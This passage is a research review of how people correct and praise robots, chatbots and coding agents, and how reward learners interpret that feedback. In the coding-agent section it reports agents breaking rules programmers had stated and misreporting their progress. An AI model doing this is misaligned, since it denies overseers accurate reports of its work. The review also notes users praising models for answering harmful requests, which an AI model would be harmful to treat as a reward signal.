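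In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. It failed in 9 of 50 attempts. A correction to move slightly forward and down fixed 5 of those failures. But when the researchers applied it to all 50 attempts, it also caused 8 of the 41 successful ones to fail, so the robot did worse overall. The correction helped in some cases, but it didn't specify that the robot should use it only when about to miss.

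Reusing a correction worked much better when the robot kept making the same mistake. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it missed its grasp in a consistent way. In each of two tests with a familiar object, its successes rose from 10 in 30 trials to 30 in 30 when it was given one sentence of correction for each failing run of ten trials. A learner that is told "a bit lower" therefore needs to determine whether its error is consistent before it changes its behaviour permanently.

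A robot also has to work out how much "a bit" is. Kwon and colleagues' system turned "slightly" into 30% to 50% of the largest movement the controller allowed, a range the researchers chose after a few trials. Another robot's owner might mean a different amount.

### What if the correction is wrong?

Recent work on mistaken corrections mostly uses mistakes invented by researchers. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes corrections from both scripts and real people. In the scripted part, a simulated user wants a robot to keep coffee away from electronics. At first the only object in view is a bowl. The user wrongly assumes that it matters and says "Go near the bowl," so the robot adds the bowl to its list of features. Two scenes later, the robot moves towards a laptop because the bowl is next to it, and the user has to say "Wait, ignore the bowl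 now."

In the next scripted scene, the user's feedback is true but incomplete. A phone lies by the laptop, and the robot avoids the phone only because it is avoiding the laptop. The user sees nothing wrong and says "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The robot learns nothing about phones, which becomes obvious only when someone takes the laptop away. People mostly correct mistakes they can see, so they may not notice what the robot hasn't learned while it is behaving well.

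In the part with real people, 12 participants, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, typed their own corrections. In each of 15 scenes, they compared the robot's movement with a target movement and wrote feedback to bring the two closer together. The researchers call this feedback imprecise, but their system learned the right preferences from it when they combined it with expert demonstrations. They don't say how many corrections were mistaken, or whether the novices made more mistakes than the others. The participants also had to guess a preference the researchers had chosen by comparing two movements, so they may have made more mistakes than people describing their own wishes would.

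In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) examined what a robot should do if a correction might be false. They used a text-based household simulation with no human participants. At 162 points in different tasks, a simulated user told the robot where to find an object. The researchers paired each true claim with a false one and wrote both in three styles, which gave 972 corrections. The robot could accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the user.

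The method chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. In one example, the penalty is 1 for acting on a false claim or rejecting a true one, 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. The user says that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. If the robot thinks this is as likely to be false as true, accepting or rejecting the claim without checking has an expected penalty of 0.5, so it looks. It finds a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. If it had been 95% sure that the user was right, the expected penalty for accepting would have been only 0.05, and it would have accepted the claim without looking.

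A version that also had information about where objects are usually kept made 4 wrong decisions in 340 test cases and 4 in a second set of 308. In the second set, a version that relied only on the usual locations, without looking or asking, made 32 wrong decisions.

These error rates probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Knowing the usual locations was enough to pick the true claim from 71 of 85 pairs in one set and 69 of 77 in the other, so many of the false claims were implausible. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their false claims need not resemble natural mistakes. An owner who misremembers where she left the salt, for example, will probably name another sensible cupboard. Half of the claims were also false by design, so that proportion is not an estimate of how often real users are wrong.

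Also, a robot can check facts by looking, but not preferences. It can open a cabinet to see whether the salt is there, but it can't inspect the kitchen to find out whether its owner dislikes seeing the salt there. If she mistakenly says she does, the robot can only ask her or wait for her later remarks to contradict what she said.

### One block, four names

Teachers in the Arizona transcripts used words inconsistently. Kaochar and colleagues report that teachers in WubbleWorld commonly used several words for the same object without saying that the words meant the same thing. In one lesson that Morrison and colleagues published, the teacher called the red objects blocks, cubes and boxes. Another teacher asked for "a blue box" and later for "the blue block". A third began with "red squares" and then, unusually, explained the change, saying "a square is a box".

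The experimenters may have encouraged some of this. They used the word "boxes" in the task description they read to teachers, but "blocks" in their list of controls. The teachers seem to have added "cube" and "square" themselves.

The changes caused the most confusion in the lessons with garbled text, where the student had to work out what each new word meant. When one teacher switched from "block" to "cube", the student saw "ploms" become "vety" and had no way to tell that the words were related. The student asked what "cubes" were, and the teacher replied "cubes is more than one cube". The student, who couldn't read "cube" either, wrote "stop telling me that". The teacher then switched to "box", which happened to be one of the words the program left intact.

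A robot with an ordinary vocabulary could match "cube" to "block". But it might still search the room for a second object if it treated different words as usually meaning different things, as the program that learned "remove red" and "remove cyan" did. Its makers also couldn't list every synonym in advance. Gil describes an experiment in which, after 100 people had named a set of objects, there was still more than a one in four chance that the next person would come up with a new name.

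Teachers could be inconsistent about numbers as well as names. The one who started with "squares" told the student that it would need six boxes for the wall, then told it to "place six boxes" in a straight line. When there were five, she said there were enough red boxes. She later asked for five in a line, but finally wrote "that's four straight boxes" and "it's great", and moved on to the blue box. The six may have included the blue box, since the finished wall was meant to have five red boxes and one blue. She had watched the student knock the line out of place several times before she accepted four, and had probably settled for less. A learner that took each message as complete and true would conclude that the wall needed six boxes, then five, then four.

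## How do people give feedback to language-model assistants and the robots they control?

In most of the studies so far, people taught because an experimenter had asked them to. People also correct chatbots and coding agents every day, usually because they want an answer or a working program. They rarely praise these systems, and much of their feedback is a repeated or more detailed request.

### Robots taught by chat

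Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, had 35 people teach simulated robots by typing. The participants weren't engineers or researchers and didn't know how the robots' code worked. The study used 78 tasks and five kinds of robot, including a robot dog and a pair of arms. A language model turned each message into code, the robot moved, and the user watched and typed again. Each session covered one task and ended when the user marked it as a success or a failure, with at most seven rounds of feedback. Each person taught about ten sessions a day.

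Users could write whatever they liked about the robot's behaviour. When the robot dog had to hop while turning counterclockwise, one user wrote "wrong direction, keep hopping but turn the opposite direction". The user criticised the turn, implied that the hopping was right and said what to do next. Successful sessions took two or three messages on average, and failed ones took five or six.

Liang and colleagues don't count how often users praised, criticised or instructed the robots. Users could also rate each reply as good or bad with buttons, which probably replaced some typed praise and criticism.

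The researchers then trained the language model on 299 successful sessions and reworded copies of them. One version learned to predict the rest of a conversation, including what the user would type next. Before each reply, it generated eight continuations, picked the shortest one that ended in success and carried out its first step. It in effect learned its feedback model from transcripts, whereas most of the reward learners described earlier start with a formula.

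Users tested the original and trained models without knowing which one they were talking to. On tasks left out of training, the success rate rose from 39% with the original model to 66% with the trained one, and the average number of messages in a successful session fell from 2.4 to 1.9. Adding failed sessions to the training data lowered the success rate on these tasks by 14 percentage points.

### How did the most successful users write?

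Liang and colleagues ranked users by their success rate, giving difficult tasks more weight, and called the top quarter "top users". They then used a language model to map every message so that messages with similar meanings lay close together. The messages clustered mainly by robot, because the robots can do different things. Only the dog, for example, can raise a paw. In some cases, top users' messages also clustered apart from those of other people teaching the same robot.

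This may reflect a different way of teaching or different tasks. The top users' training sessions covered only 11 of 50 tasks, and messages about different tasks would appear in different places on the map even if everyone wrote in the same style.

The researchers also had GPT-4 label the messages for four traits. Both groups gave detailed feedback, but top users were kinder and other users gave more numbers and measurements. Liang and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Top users may have been kinder because it is easier to be polite to a robot that is doing what you want. Other users may have seemed more quantitative because their sessions were longer. The researchers counted a whole session as quantitative if any message in it was, and less successful users probably had more of the long, failed sessions.

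Many top users said they started with a simple instruction, watched the robot, and added detail only if the result wasn't good enough. One compared instructing the robot to talking to a toddler who needs short sentences but knows the vocabulary of a university physics textbook.

The researchers marked the top users' sessions during training and afterwards had the model treat everyone as a top user. In tests with two of the robots, leaving out these marks lowered the success rate on new tasks by 10.5 points. Training on only the top users' sessions lowered it by 21.7 points, so the other users' sessions were useful too.

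The later robot studies described above collected few or no corrections in ordinary users' own words. Logs of chatbots and coding agents contain far more.

### What do people tell a chatbot?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations that had more than one user message. Removing offensive and non-English ones left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

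| Category | Example | Number | Closest form of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | Instruction |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | Question |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 | Evaluation with an instruction or explanation |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Evaluation |
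| Praise or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 | Evaluation |

A second person labelled some of the same conversations. The two labellers' agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.65 (Cohen's kappa). When both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

Users gave praise only nine times in 223 conversations, whereas in the robot and game studies praise usually outnumbered criticism. By the researchers' definitions, negative feedback was about ten times as common as positive feedback. But these definitions count every rephrased request and every request for clarification as negative, and someone who asks "Are you sure?" may only be checking. Users said outright that something was wrong in 31 messages, about three and a half times as often as they gave praise.

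Rephrasing seems to replace some criticism, since people rephrased slightly more often than they said outright that a reply was wrong. When people rephrase a request, they tell the model more about what they want, but not what was wrong with its reply. They may also rephrase because they realise that the first request was unclear. In the wall-building lessons that Ramaraj and colleagues studied, only two of the ten teachers often revised their own wording.

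In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same five categories but labelled every user message after the first. Their 109 conversations came from LMSYS and from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing them. Feedback appeared in 58% of second messages in LMSYS and 88% in WildChat, and in nearly all messages from the fifth on, but praise was again rare.

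Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which the 2024 study had already found feedback, so the LMSYS figure is not a typical rate. The definition of feedback is also broad. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot wasn't good enough. In a robot study, a coder would probably label it an instruction.

Users sometimes gave praise for behavior that a model's developers wouldn't want to encourage. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find 1,000 requests in each collection that had led to praise. On average, these requests were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read them and found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests it could have refused. Some LMSYS users were also trying to get the model to do something harmful, and praised it to encourage it to continue.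 A system that treats all praise as a sign of a good answer would also learn from these conversations.

### When people say nothing

Chatbot users often don't mention the model's mistakes. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of cases where the model failed.

A lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a chatbot's answer was right. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, and users complain about 21% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. They complain about roughly 4 answers and say nothing about the other 96, of which about 16 are wrong. If an answer draws no complaint, the estimated chance that it is wrong should therefore fall only from 20% to about 16.5%.

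People may have become more willing to give feedback as chatbots have improved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the LMSYS conversations with a sample of 100 from a 2019 chatbot. The older sample had 48 labelled errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Per conversation, that is less than half as much feedback as in LMSYS, even without counting praise. The researchers suggest that users expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally.

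### Does training on the feedback help?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) used a language model to search the whole LMSYS collection for feedback, and it picked out 173,859 examples. Many of these were probably wrong. In a test against the hand-labelled conversations, only 58 of the 134 passages the model picked out were correct, although the researchers considered many of the others debatable.

They then trained three models on about 8,400 replies that users had apparently praised. A human judge preferred the largest trained model's answers to those of the original version in 77% of comparisons. But the original had never been trained as a chatbot, so almost any chat data might have helped. To check this, the researchers trained another copy on the same number of randomly chosen chats. GPT-4, as judge, preferred this copy to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained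 on praised replies. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training on chats of any kind. Further training that also used criticised replies raised the figure to 79%.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful. They had GPT-4o-mini replace replies that users had complained about, either with access to the complaint or by answering the original request from scratch. They then trained two smaller models on sets of 20,000 replacements, each drawn from either LMSYS or WildChat. The two models and two sources gave four comparisons on each of two tests.

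On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short question pairs, models trained on the replies informed by complaints scored higher in three comparisons and almost the same in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they scored lower in all four, with 31.8 instead of 51.7 in the worst case. Liu and colleagues suggest that people already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely.

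In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the usual tests hide how useful feedback is. They took 1,000 complaints from real chats and had two models revise the replies, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of cases in which the stronger model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and the weaker model's share from 26% to 53%.

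The researchers then looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. They gave both revisions and the user's original request, but not the complaint, to another language model. It preferred the revision that fixed the problem in only 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. Liu and colleagues' results also depended heavily on whether their automatic judge was given the complaint. On LMSYS, the judge preferred replies informed by complaints to those written from scratch 48% of the time with the complaint and 19% without it.

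The 2026 figures for real chats need some caution. A revision counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which favors the model that had seen the complaint, and the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is stronger for a second set of replies, in which the researchers had planted errors. The kappa for that set was 0.81, and feedback raised the stronger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the weaker one's from 43% to 78%. These results show that people's complaints contain information a model can use to fix a reply, but not that training on the complaints improves its answers to other questions, which Liu and colleagues tested.

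Before running the experiment on real chats, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. They kept 48% of the complaints. The complaints they removed would be more useful for training a reward learner for one household, because they are about what a particular person wants.

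### How do programmers correct coding agents?

Coding agents edit files and run commands for a programmer, who watches and replies, so their logs are closer to the robot studies than most chatbot conversations are. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to make their logs public. They sorted what they call pushback into three categories:

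- Corrections redirect the agent or supply missing information, as in "you changed the wrong file".
- Rejections refuse or undo its work without saying what would be better, as in "undo that".
- Failure reports say that something doesn't work, as in "it's still crashing".

In sessions with Claude Code, the agent most programmers in the collection used, about 46% of messages contained pushback. Programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. One programmer asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began to install software. The programmer stopped it and repeated the request word for word, without saying what was wrong.

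The 46% overstates how often programmers criticised the agent, because a correction such as "actually, let's do X instead" can be a change of mind rather than a response to a mistake. A language model labelled the messages and was told to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases that contained words such as "wrong" or "I said". In 79 of 100 messages, it agreed with human labels on whether there was any pushback. The scheme has no category for praise and counts "Good, also add unit tests" as an ordinary message, so the results can't be used to tell how often programmers praised the agent.

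Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They searched 20,574 sessions, including an earlier release of SWE-chat, for breakdowns revealed by the programmer's objections. A language model had to support each case with quotations, and a second check removed nearly half of the cases, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Command-line sessions like those in SWE-chat had only about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages. Several messages could be about the same breakdown, which would explain part of the gap between this figure and 46%.

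The most common objection, in 38% of breakdowns, was that the agent had broken a rule the programmer had already stated, such as marking tasks as done only after explicit approval. In 27%, the agent had misunderstood what the programmer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its progress, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. (A breakdown could have more than one label.)

Programmers rarely confirmed that a problem had been solved, and only 9% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution in the conversation. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to report failures than to confirm successes. Programmers may also have fixed the code themselves, which the logs wouldn't show. An agent that waits for praise before treating a correction as successful would therefore miss most of its successes.

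Corrections can also contain new requirements. *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions with coding assistants, found that when programmers corrected the assistant or described a fault, they often mentioned constraints for the first time. A correction therefore doesn't always mean that the assistant ignored an instruction.

Programmers' comments also depend on what the agent does. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used 89 recorded sessions to build simulated users that could respond to new agents. For each session, a language model listed what the programmer wanted, what would satisfy them and what had led them to make each request. For example, if a programmer had objected to an early commit (a saved change to the project), the simulated user would object only if the new agent also committed too early. A simpler version, which was given the requests but not what had led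 to them, asked for something earlier than the real programmer had in 78% of its runs, compared with 33% for the full version. The real programmers seem to have made many of their requests only when the agent's work prompted them.

### Teaching or just getting the task done

People's aims may explain much of the contrast with the robot studies. A teacher wants the learner to do better next time, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe mostly wants the recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) similarly note that correcting a model can get users a better answer, whereas thanking it does less for them. Rephrasing also fits this aim, since asking again may be the quickest way to get the right answer.

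In the mushroom experiment, people gave fewer instructions and more descriptions when they expected the learner to use their advice for longer. A chatbot that won't remember a conversation can use advice only until that conversation ends, so its user has little reason to explain general preferences. In the LMSYS sample, 18 of the 31 outright criticisms included information about the error or how to fix it. This is a kind of explanation, but it may apply only to the reply being criticized.

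Programmers often return to the same project, so they have more reason to state lasting rules. Some of the rules that agents broke in Tang and colleagues' study would apply to later work, such as the rule about waiting for approval. *Programming by Chat* reports that almost 7% of messages involved documentation, and that programmers had planning documents made to record their intentions from one session to the next. These findings fit the idea that people state more lasting rules when they expect to return to a project, although neither study tested it.

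The people in Liang and colleagues' study were somewhere in between. The researchers asked them to teach. But the robot and the chat reset after every session, and the next task was chosen at random, so people had little reason to explain a preference that would matter only later.

Other differences could explain why praise was rarer in the chat logs. The partners in TEACh were human, so courtesy may have mattered more. Many LMSYS users were there to compare models, and may have repeated a question to see whether the answer changed. Teachers in the collecting game had to wait for each round to end before they could type, which gave them an obvious moment to say "Great job".

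An experiment could separate people's aims from these other differences by giving everyone the same assistant and the same tasks. Researchers would tell half the participants that the assistant will remember their feedback when they return the following week, and the other half that it will forget everything. If the first group praises the assistant more and gives more general explanations, it would be because they expect it to learn. The assistant would have to behave identically for both groups during the first session, because an assistant that was already using its memory might also get more praise for doing better work.

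## Which assumptions of reward learners fit what people say?

None of the six assumptions that reward learners often rely on holds for every teacher, but some are much safer than others. Designers also need to know whether dropping an assumption helps. For several of the proposed repairs, the only evidence comes from simulated teachers, which follow the researchers' formulas exactly.

### Can the learner know in advance what form feedback will take?

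A reward learner can assume that feedback takes one form if the interface allows only one. People who can speak freely mix forms, often within a few messages, and a learner built for one form will ignore or misread the others. For example, a learner that expects only praise and blame might take "Pink squares are valuable" as approval of whatever it has just done.

The learner that Sumers and colleagues built for the shape game accepts all three forms of feedback. Its feedback model, in which the sentiment ζ is f · w plus random noise, can be written as

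ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

Here f lists the features that the remark concerns, w lists the weights, and the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ². The learner's first guess about each weight is also a bell curve, centred on 0 with a variance of 25. That puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of values that players had seen in practice rounds. The researchers set σ² to 0.5, small enough that the learner treats each remark as almost exact.

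Suppose the learner has collected equal numbers of pink squares and yellow triangles, and the teacher types "good job", which scores 15 for sentiment. Both kinds of object get half of f, so f = (0.5, 0.5). The new estimate for each weight is

(25 × 0.5) / (25 × 0.5² + 25 × 0.5² + 0.5) × 15 = (12.5 / 13) × 15 ≈ 14.4

Both weights move to 14.4, even if the teacher dislikes yellow triangles and was pleased only because the pink squares outweighed them. The update leaves little uncertainty about the average of the two weights but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the difference between them. If the teacher had typed "pink squares are good" with the same sentiment, f would be (1, 0), so the weight for pink squares would move to 14.7 and the weight for yellow triangles would stay at 0.

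A later description can correct the mistake, but with a side effect. If the teacher next types "yellow triangles are bad", with a sentiment of −15, the estimate for triangles falls to −13.9 and the estimate for squares rises to 40.7, because the average must still be near 15 to fit the praise. The learner now ranks the two kinds correctly, but it would accept two yellow triangles to get one pink square, which is the wrong choice if the teacher likes squares about as much as she dislikes triangles.

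This learner could read free text only because the researchers had listed the words players were likely to use for colours, shapes and corners. Language models make such lists unnecessary, but they still seem to benefit from guidance. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, prompts a language model separately to check whether a correction calls for adding, widening or dropping a feature. On seven navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The same model scored between 0.64 and 0.99 when given a single prompt to rewrite the whole list of features, and it did worst on the problem that only required adding one. The model was GPT-4o, which is far behind current ones, so a newer model might need less help.

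FLEX uses language only to identify which features matter, and learns their weights from demonstrations. It therefore does not use the word "further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". It also relies on the language model's common sense, which fails when an owner's preferences are unusual.

Other researchers have combined several forms of feedback without asking the learner to tell them apart. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers ten simulated tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk or steering a car through traffic. The researchers generated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a model on each kind and then combined the six models. In one task the combination did as well as the best single model, but in another it did no better than the average of the six. Early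 tests suggested that combining only some of the kinds works better than combining them all.

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, used simulated teachers who gave either instruction, by naming the right action, or evaluation, by scoring the learner's own action. The learner had to reach a goal in a small grid without entering forbidden squares. More instruction kept rule-breaking low, and more evaluation helped the learner reach the goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference. This is encouraging because the proportions people use vary so much from task to task.

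Jeon and colleagues tested their idea that the form of feedback a person chooses is itself a clue to what they want. In their test, a person could either correct a robot near lava or switch it off. A learner that considered why the person chose one form over the other ruled out more reward functions than a learner that used only the correction or switch-off itself. The advantage disappeared when the choice was random. In speech, the choice often depends on circumstances as well as preferences. People teaching wall-building never said "you should have", probably because a misplaced block could still be moved, so a learner would be wrong to treat the phrase's absence as evidence about the wall they wanted.

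Of the six assumptions, this is the easiest to give up, because a learner can usually recover the form from the words.

### Does praise refer to what the learner has just done?

Feedback usually refers to the learner's last action when the teacher has to wait for the learner to finish, as in the shape game. When people can speak at any time, they also approve of actions the learner is about to take and encourage it in general. A learner that applies this feedback to its last action may strengthen a mistake.

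Hsiung and colleagues' simulations show how much can depend on this assumption. Their learner treated a score as a comment on its most recent action. When the teacher scored only that action, learners that planned far ahead reached the goal and broke few rules. When the teacher instead scored actions by their long-term consequences, given how the learner usually behaved, learners that planned far ahead still reached the goal but broke many rules, while short-sighted ones broke few rules but hardly ever reached the goal. The two teachers differed both in how far ahead they looked and in whether they considered the learner's habits, so either difference could explain the failure.

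Two changes have helped reward learners learn from people. Sophie's Kitchen gave teachers a separate way to point out the next object, and the virtual-dog experiments treated praise as a message about what the teacher wants. Loftin and colleagues also found that their algorithms, which treat feedback as evidence about the intended behaviour, learned a simple task faster than algorithms that treat it as a number.

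Neither repair lets a learner work out what "Yes, good!" refers to when the robot has just knocked down one building and is turning towards another. Until someone tests a solution on spoken feedback, designers would be wise to have the robot treat praise during a movement as weaker evidence than praise after it.

### Does the same act always get the same feedback?

The assumption that an action always gets the same feedback is wrong whenever teachers judge the action against what the learner usually does. Many people did this when they rewarded a dog's detour after bad behaviour but punished the same detour after better behaviour. A learner that expects fixed feedback may then unlearn good behaviour when the praise fades.

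MacGlashan and colleagues propose to fix this by interpreting feedback as the action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour. They prove that their algorithm, COACH, converges on a policy that no small change would improve. COACH adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating a reward function, but a reward learner can interpret feedback the same way.

The owner who values the kitchen at 1, the hallway at 5 and the living room at 7 gives the hallway +2 while the robot alternates between kitchen and hallway, and −1 once it alternates between hallway and living room. A learner that treats feedback as fixed can only average the two scores to +0.5. A learner that treats each score as an advantage can work out a difference in value from it. If the robot chooses two places equally often, the advantage of one is half the difference between their values. The +2 therefore means that the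 hallway is worth 4 more than the kitchen, and the −1 means that it is worth 2 less than the living room, both of which match the owner's values.

The repair works only if the owner knows how the robot usually behaves. Suppose she has been away and doesn't know that it has started using the living room. She finds it in the hallway and gives it +2 for avoiding the kitchen. The robot, comparing the hallway with the living room, infers that the hallway is worth 4 more than the living room, when it is really worth 2 less. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people picture a learner's policy and how that differs from the actual policy. Not everyone in their experiment followed the formula, so a reward learner should treat the advantage as one possible explanation of a score.

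### Does silence have a fixed meaning?

A teacher's silence doesn't always mean the same thing. It is weaker evidence of approval when the robot fails often, and chatbot users usually say nothing about errors. A learner that treats silence as approval will therefore become too confident in its mistakes, while one that treats it as disapproval will abandon good behaviour that the teacher has stopped praising.

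Loftin and colleagues' solution is to estimate the teacher's habits. Suppose half of a learner's actions are right, and there are two kinds of teacher. One mostly praises, saying "good" after 70% of right actions and "no" after 10% of wrong ones. The other mostly criticises, saying "no" after 70% of wrong actions and "good" after 10% of right ones. Both are silent the rest of the time.

| What the learner knows about the teacher | Chance that an action was right if she says nothing |
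|---|---|
| She mostly praises | 25% |
| She mostly criticises | 75% |
| She could equally well be either | 50% |
| She has said "good" once, after an earlier action | 31% |

At first, the learner can infer nothing from a teacher's silence. A single "good" makes it seven times as likely that this teacher mostly praises, so the learner treats her next silence as a sign of a mistake. In user studies, Loftin and colleagues found that people do follow different feedback strategies, and that interpreting silence correctly can speed up learning significantly. The method assumes that each teacher keeps the same habits. If a teacher stopped praising because the learner had improved, the learner would interpret her silence as disapproval, so it also has to take its own record into account.

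Knowing when people usually object could also help a learner interpret silence, which is more informative once most people would have objected. Wang and colleagues used physical corrections from 120 participants to train a model of when people intervene. It predicted interventions better than the standard assumption that people become more likely to intervene as the robot's path becomes less efficient.

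But timing helped the robot guess the target early only when the researchers left out corrections made in the last tenth of the movement. When they included these, using timing made the guess worse than using only the position and direction of the person's push. Many people waited until the end to step in, so timing may help least with some of the most common corrections. Nobody in the study gave spoken corrections, which might come sooner because speaking takes less effort than grabbing the robot's arm.

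### Is what people say complete and true?

The assumption that people are truthful holds fairly well. People who described values to tourists in the mushroom experiment were almost always truthful, so a learner can usually trust a description of what someone likes. It should be more careful with factual claims, such as where the salt is. The assumption that people's feedback is complete is much worse, because they regularly leave out things that matter.

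The "pragmatic" version of the learner in the shape game treats remarks with no detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles" or "top left", as approval and sets their sentiment to +15. It also lowers the weights of features that the teacher doesn't mention.

| Learner | Score with live teachers | Score when learning only from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
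| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | not tested |

Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds of learning. The two columns aren't directly comparable because, for the right-hand column, Sumers and colleagues drew descriptions at random from the recorded games of many teachers and tested the learners on 100 new levels. In the same test, the pragmatic learner scored 50.4 with evaluations alone and 31.7 with imperatives alone.

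With live teachers, the pragmatic learner came within two points of the human learners. The humans also saw their score after each round, which the researchers had added to keep players interested. This gave them an advantage, because they could learn something about the objects from the score whatever the teacher said. If they hadn't seen it, the pragmatic learner might have matched them.

The literal and pragmatic learners differ in both rules, so these results don't show how much each rule contributed. The first rule is probably safe, since a teacher who types only "pink circles" after a round is more likely to be recommending them than warning against them. The second is riskier outside this game. The shape game had nine kinds of object, and the teacher could see them all and had nothing else to talk about. A household has far more features. An owner who has never mentioned doorways may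 never have found one blocked, and she would be unhappy if a robot took her silence as permission to block them.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address the same problem in demonstrations. When someone shows a robot how to carry a mug and passes a laptop at a different distance each time, she may not care about that distance, or she may have been busy keeping the mug upright. Standard methods assume she doesn't care. Merker and colleagues' system instead identifies features that vary more than they would if she were attending to them, tells her which one it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop"), and asks for more demonstrations.

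The researchers tested the robot's question about a feature with 12 people and a real robot arm. After the robot asked it, new demonstrations improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is roughly the distance between the worst and best behaviour. The reward function got worse by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The differences were statistically significant but small. The researchers had told participants which four features mattered and made sure that the robot always asked about the right one, which would be harder in a home.

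A robot that learns from speech could ask in the same way: "You haven't mentioned doorways. Do you mind if I block one?" Answering takes the owner a few seconds, and the robot doesn't have to guess. It would need to choose its questions carefully, though, because it couldn't ask about everything she hasn't mentioned.

### How far does a remark reach?

Even a true remark can mislead a learner that applies it too widely. This is a particular risk with instructions, because people prefer to give them when they expect the learner to use the advice only once.

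In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues built a listener that works out the horizon and the values together:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Here s is the visible patch and u is what the guide said. For every possible set of values w and every horizon H, the listener calculates how likely a guide would be to say u, then adds up the results across horizons. An instruction suggests a short horizon, so the listener concludes mainly that the named mushroom is the best in this patch. A description suggests a longer horizon, so the listener concludes that the guide picked a feature that matters in many patches.

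The researchers gave the guides' utterances to listeners with different assumptions.

| Listener | Average points per choice in future patches | Points lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | not applicable | 12.14 |
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a fixed horizon (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 | 9.76 and 9.67 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows the real horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |

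The last column shows how far the listeners fell short of always picking the best mushroom when they also learned from the mushrooms they picked. Most of the benefit came from instructions, from which a literal listener learns least.

Surprisingly, the listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.01 more per choice than the one that was given the real horizon, a small but statistically significant difference. This suggests that people don't follow the theory exactly even when they are told the itinerary. If a guide chose an instruction suited to a long trip although the tourist was visiting only one patch, the listener that inferred the horizon could infer the longer one from her words. The listener that was given the real horizon did better when it could keep learning from experience, probably because its conclusions were less uncertain.

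All the listeners that reasoned about the guide used the same value for how reliably guides choose the best option. The researchers had tuned that value on these utterances, so the gains might be a little smaller with new guides. Still, the table provides good evidence for inferring the reach of a remark rather than fixing it in advance.

### Is it safer to assume that people aren't teaching?

Learners that infer more than the literal meaning of feedback all assume that the person is trying to be informative. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the person isn't. In its example, a robot already knows that it may use the pavement and watches someone walk to find out whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who just wants to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but a person who is teaching always walks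 on the grass to show that it is allowed.

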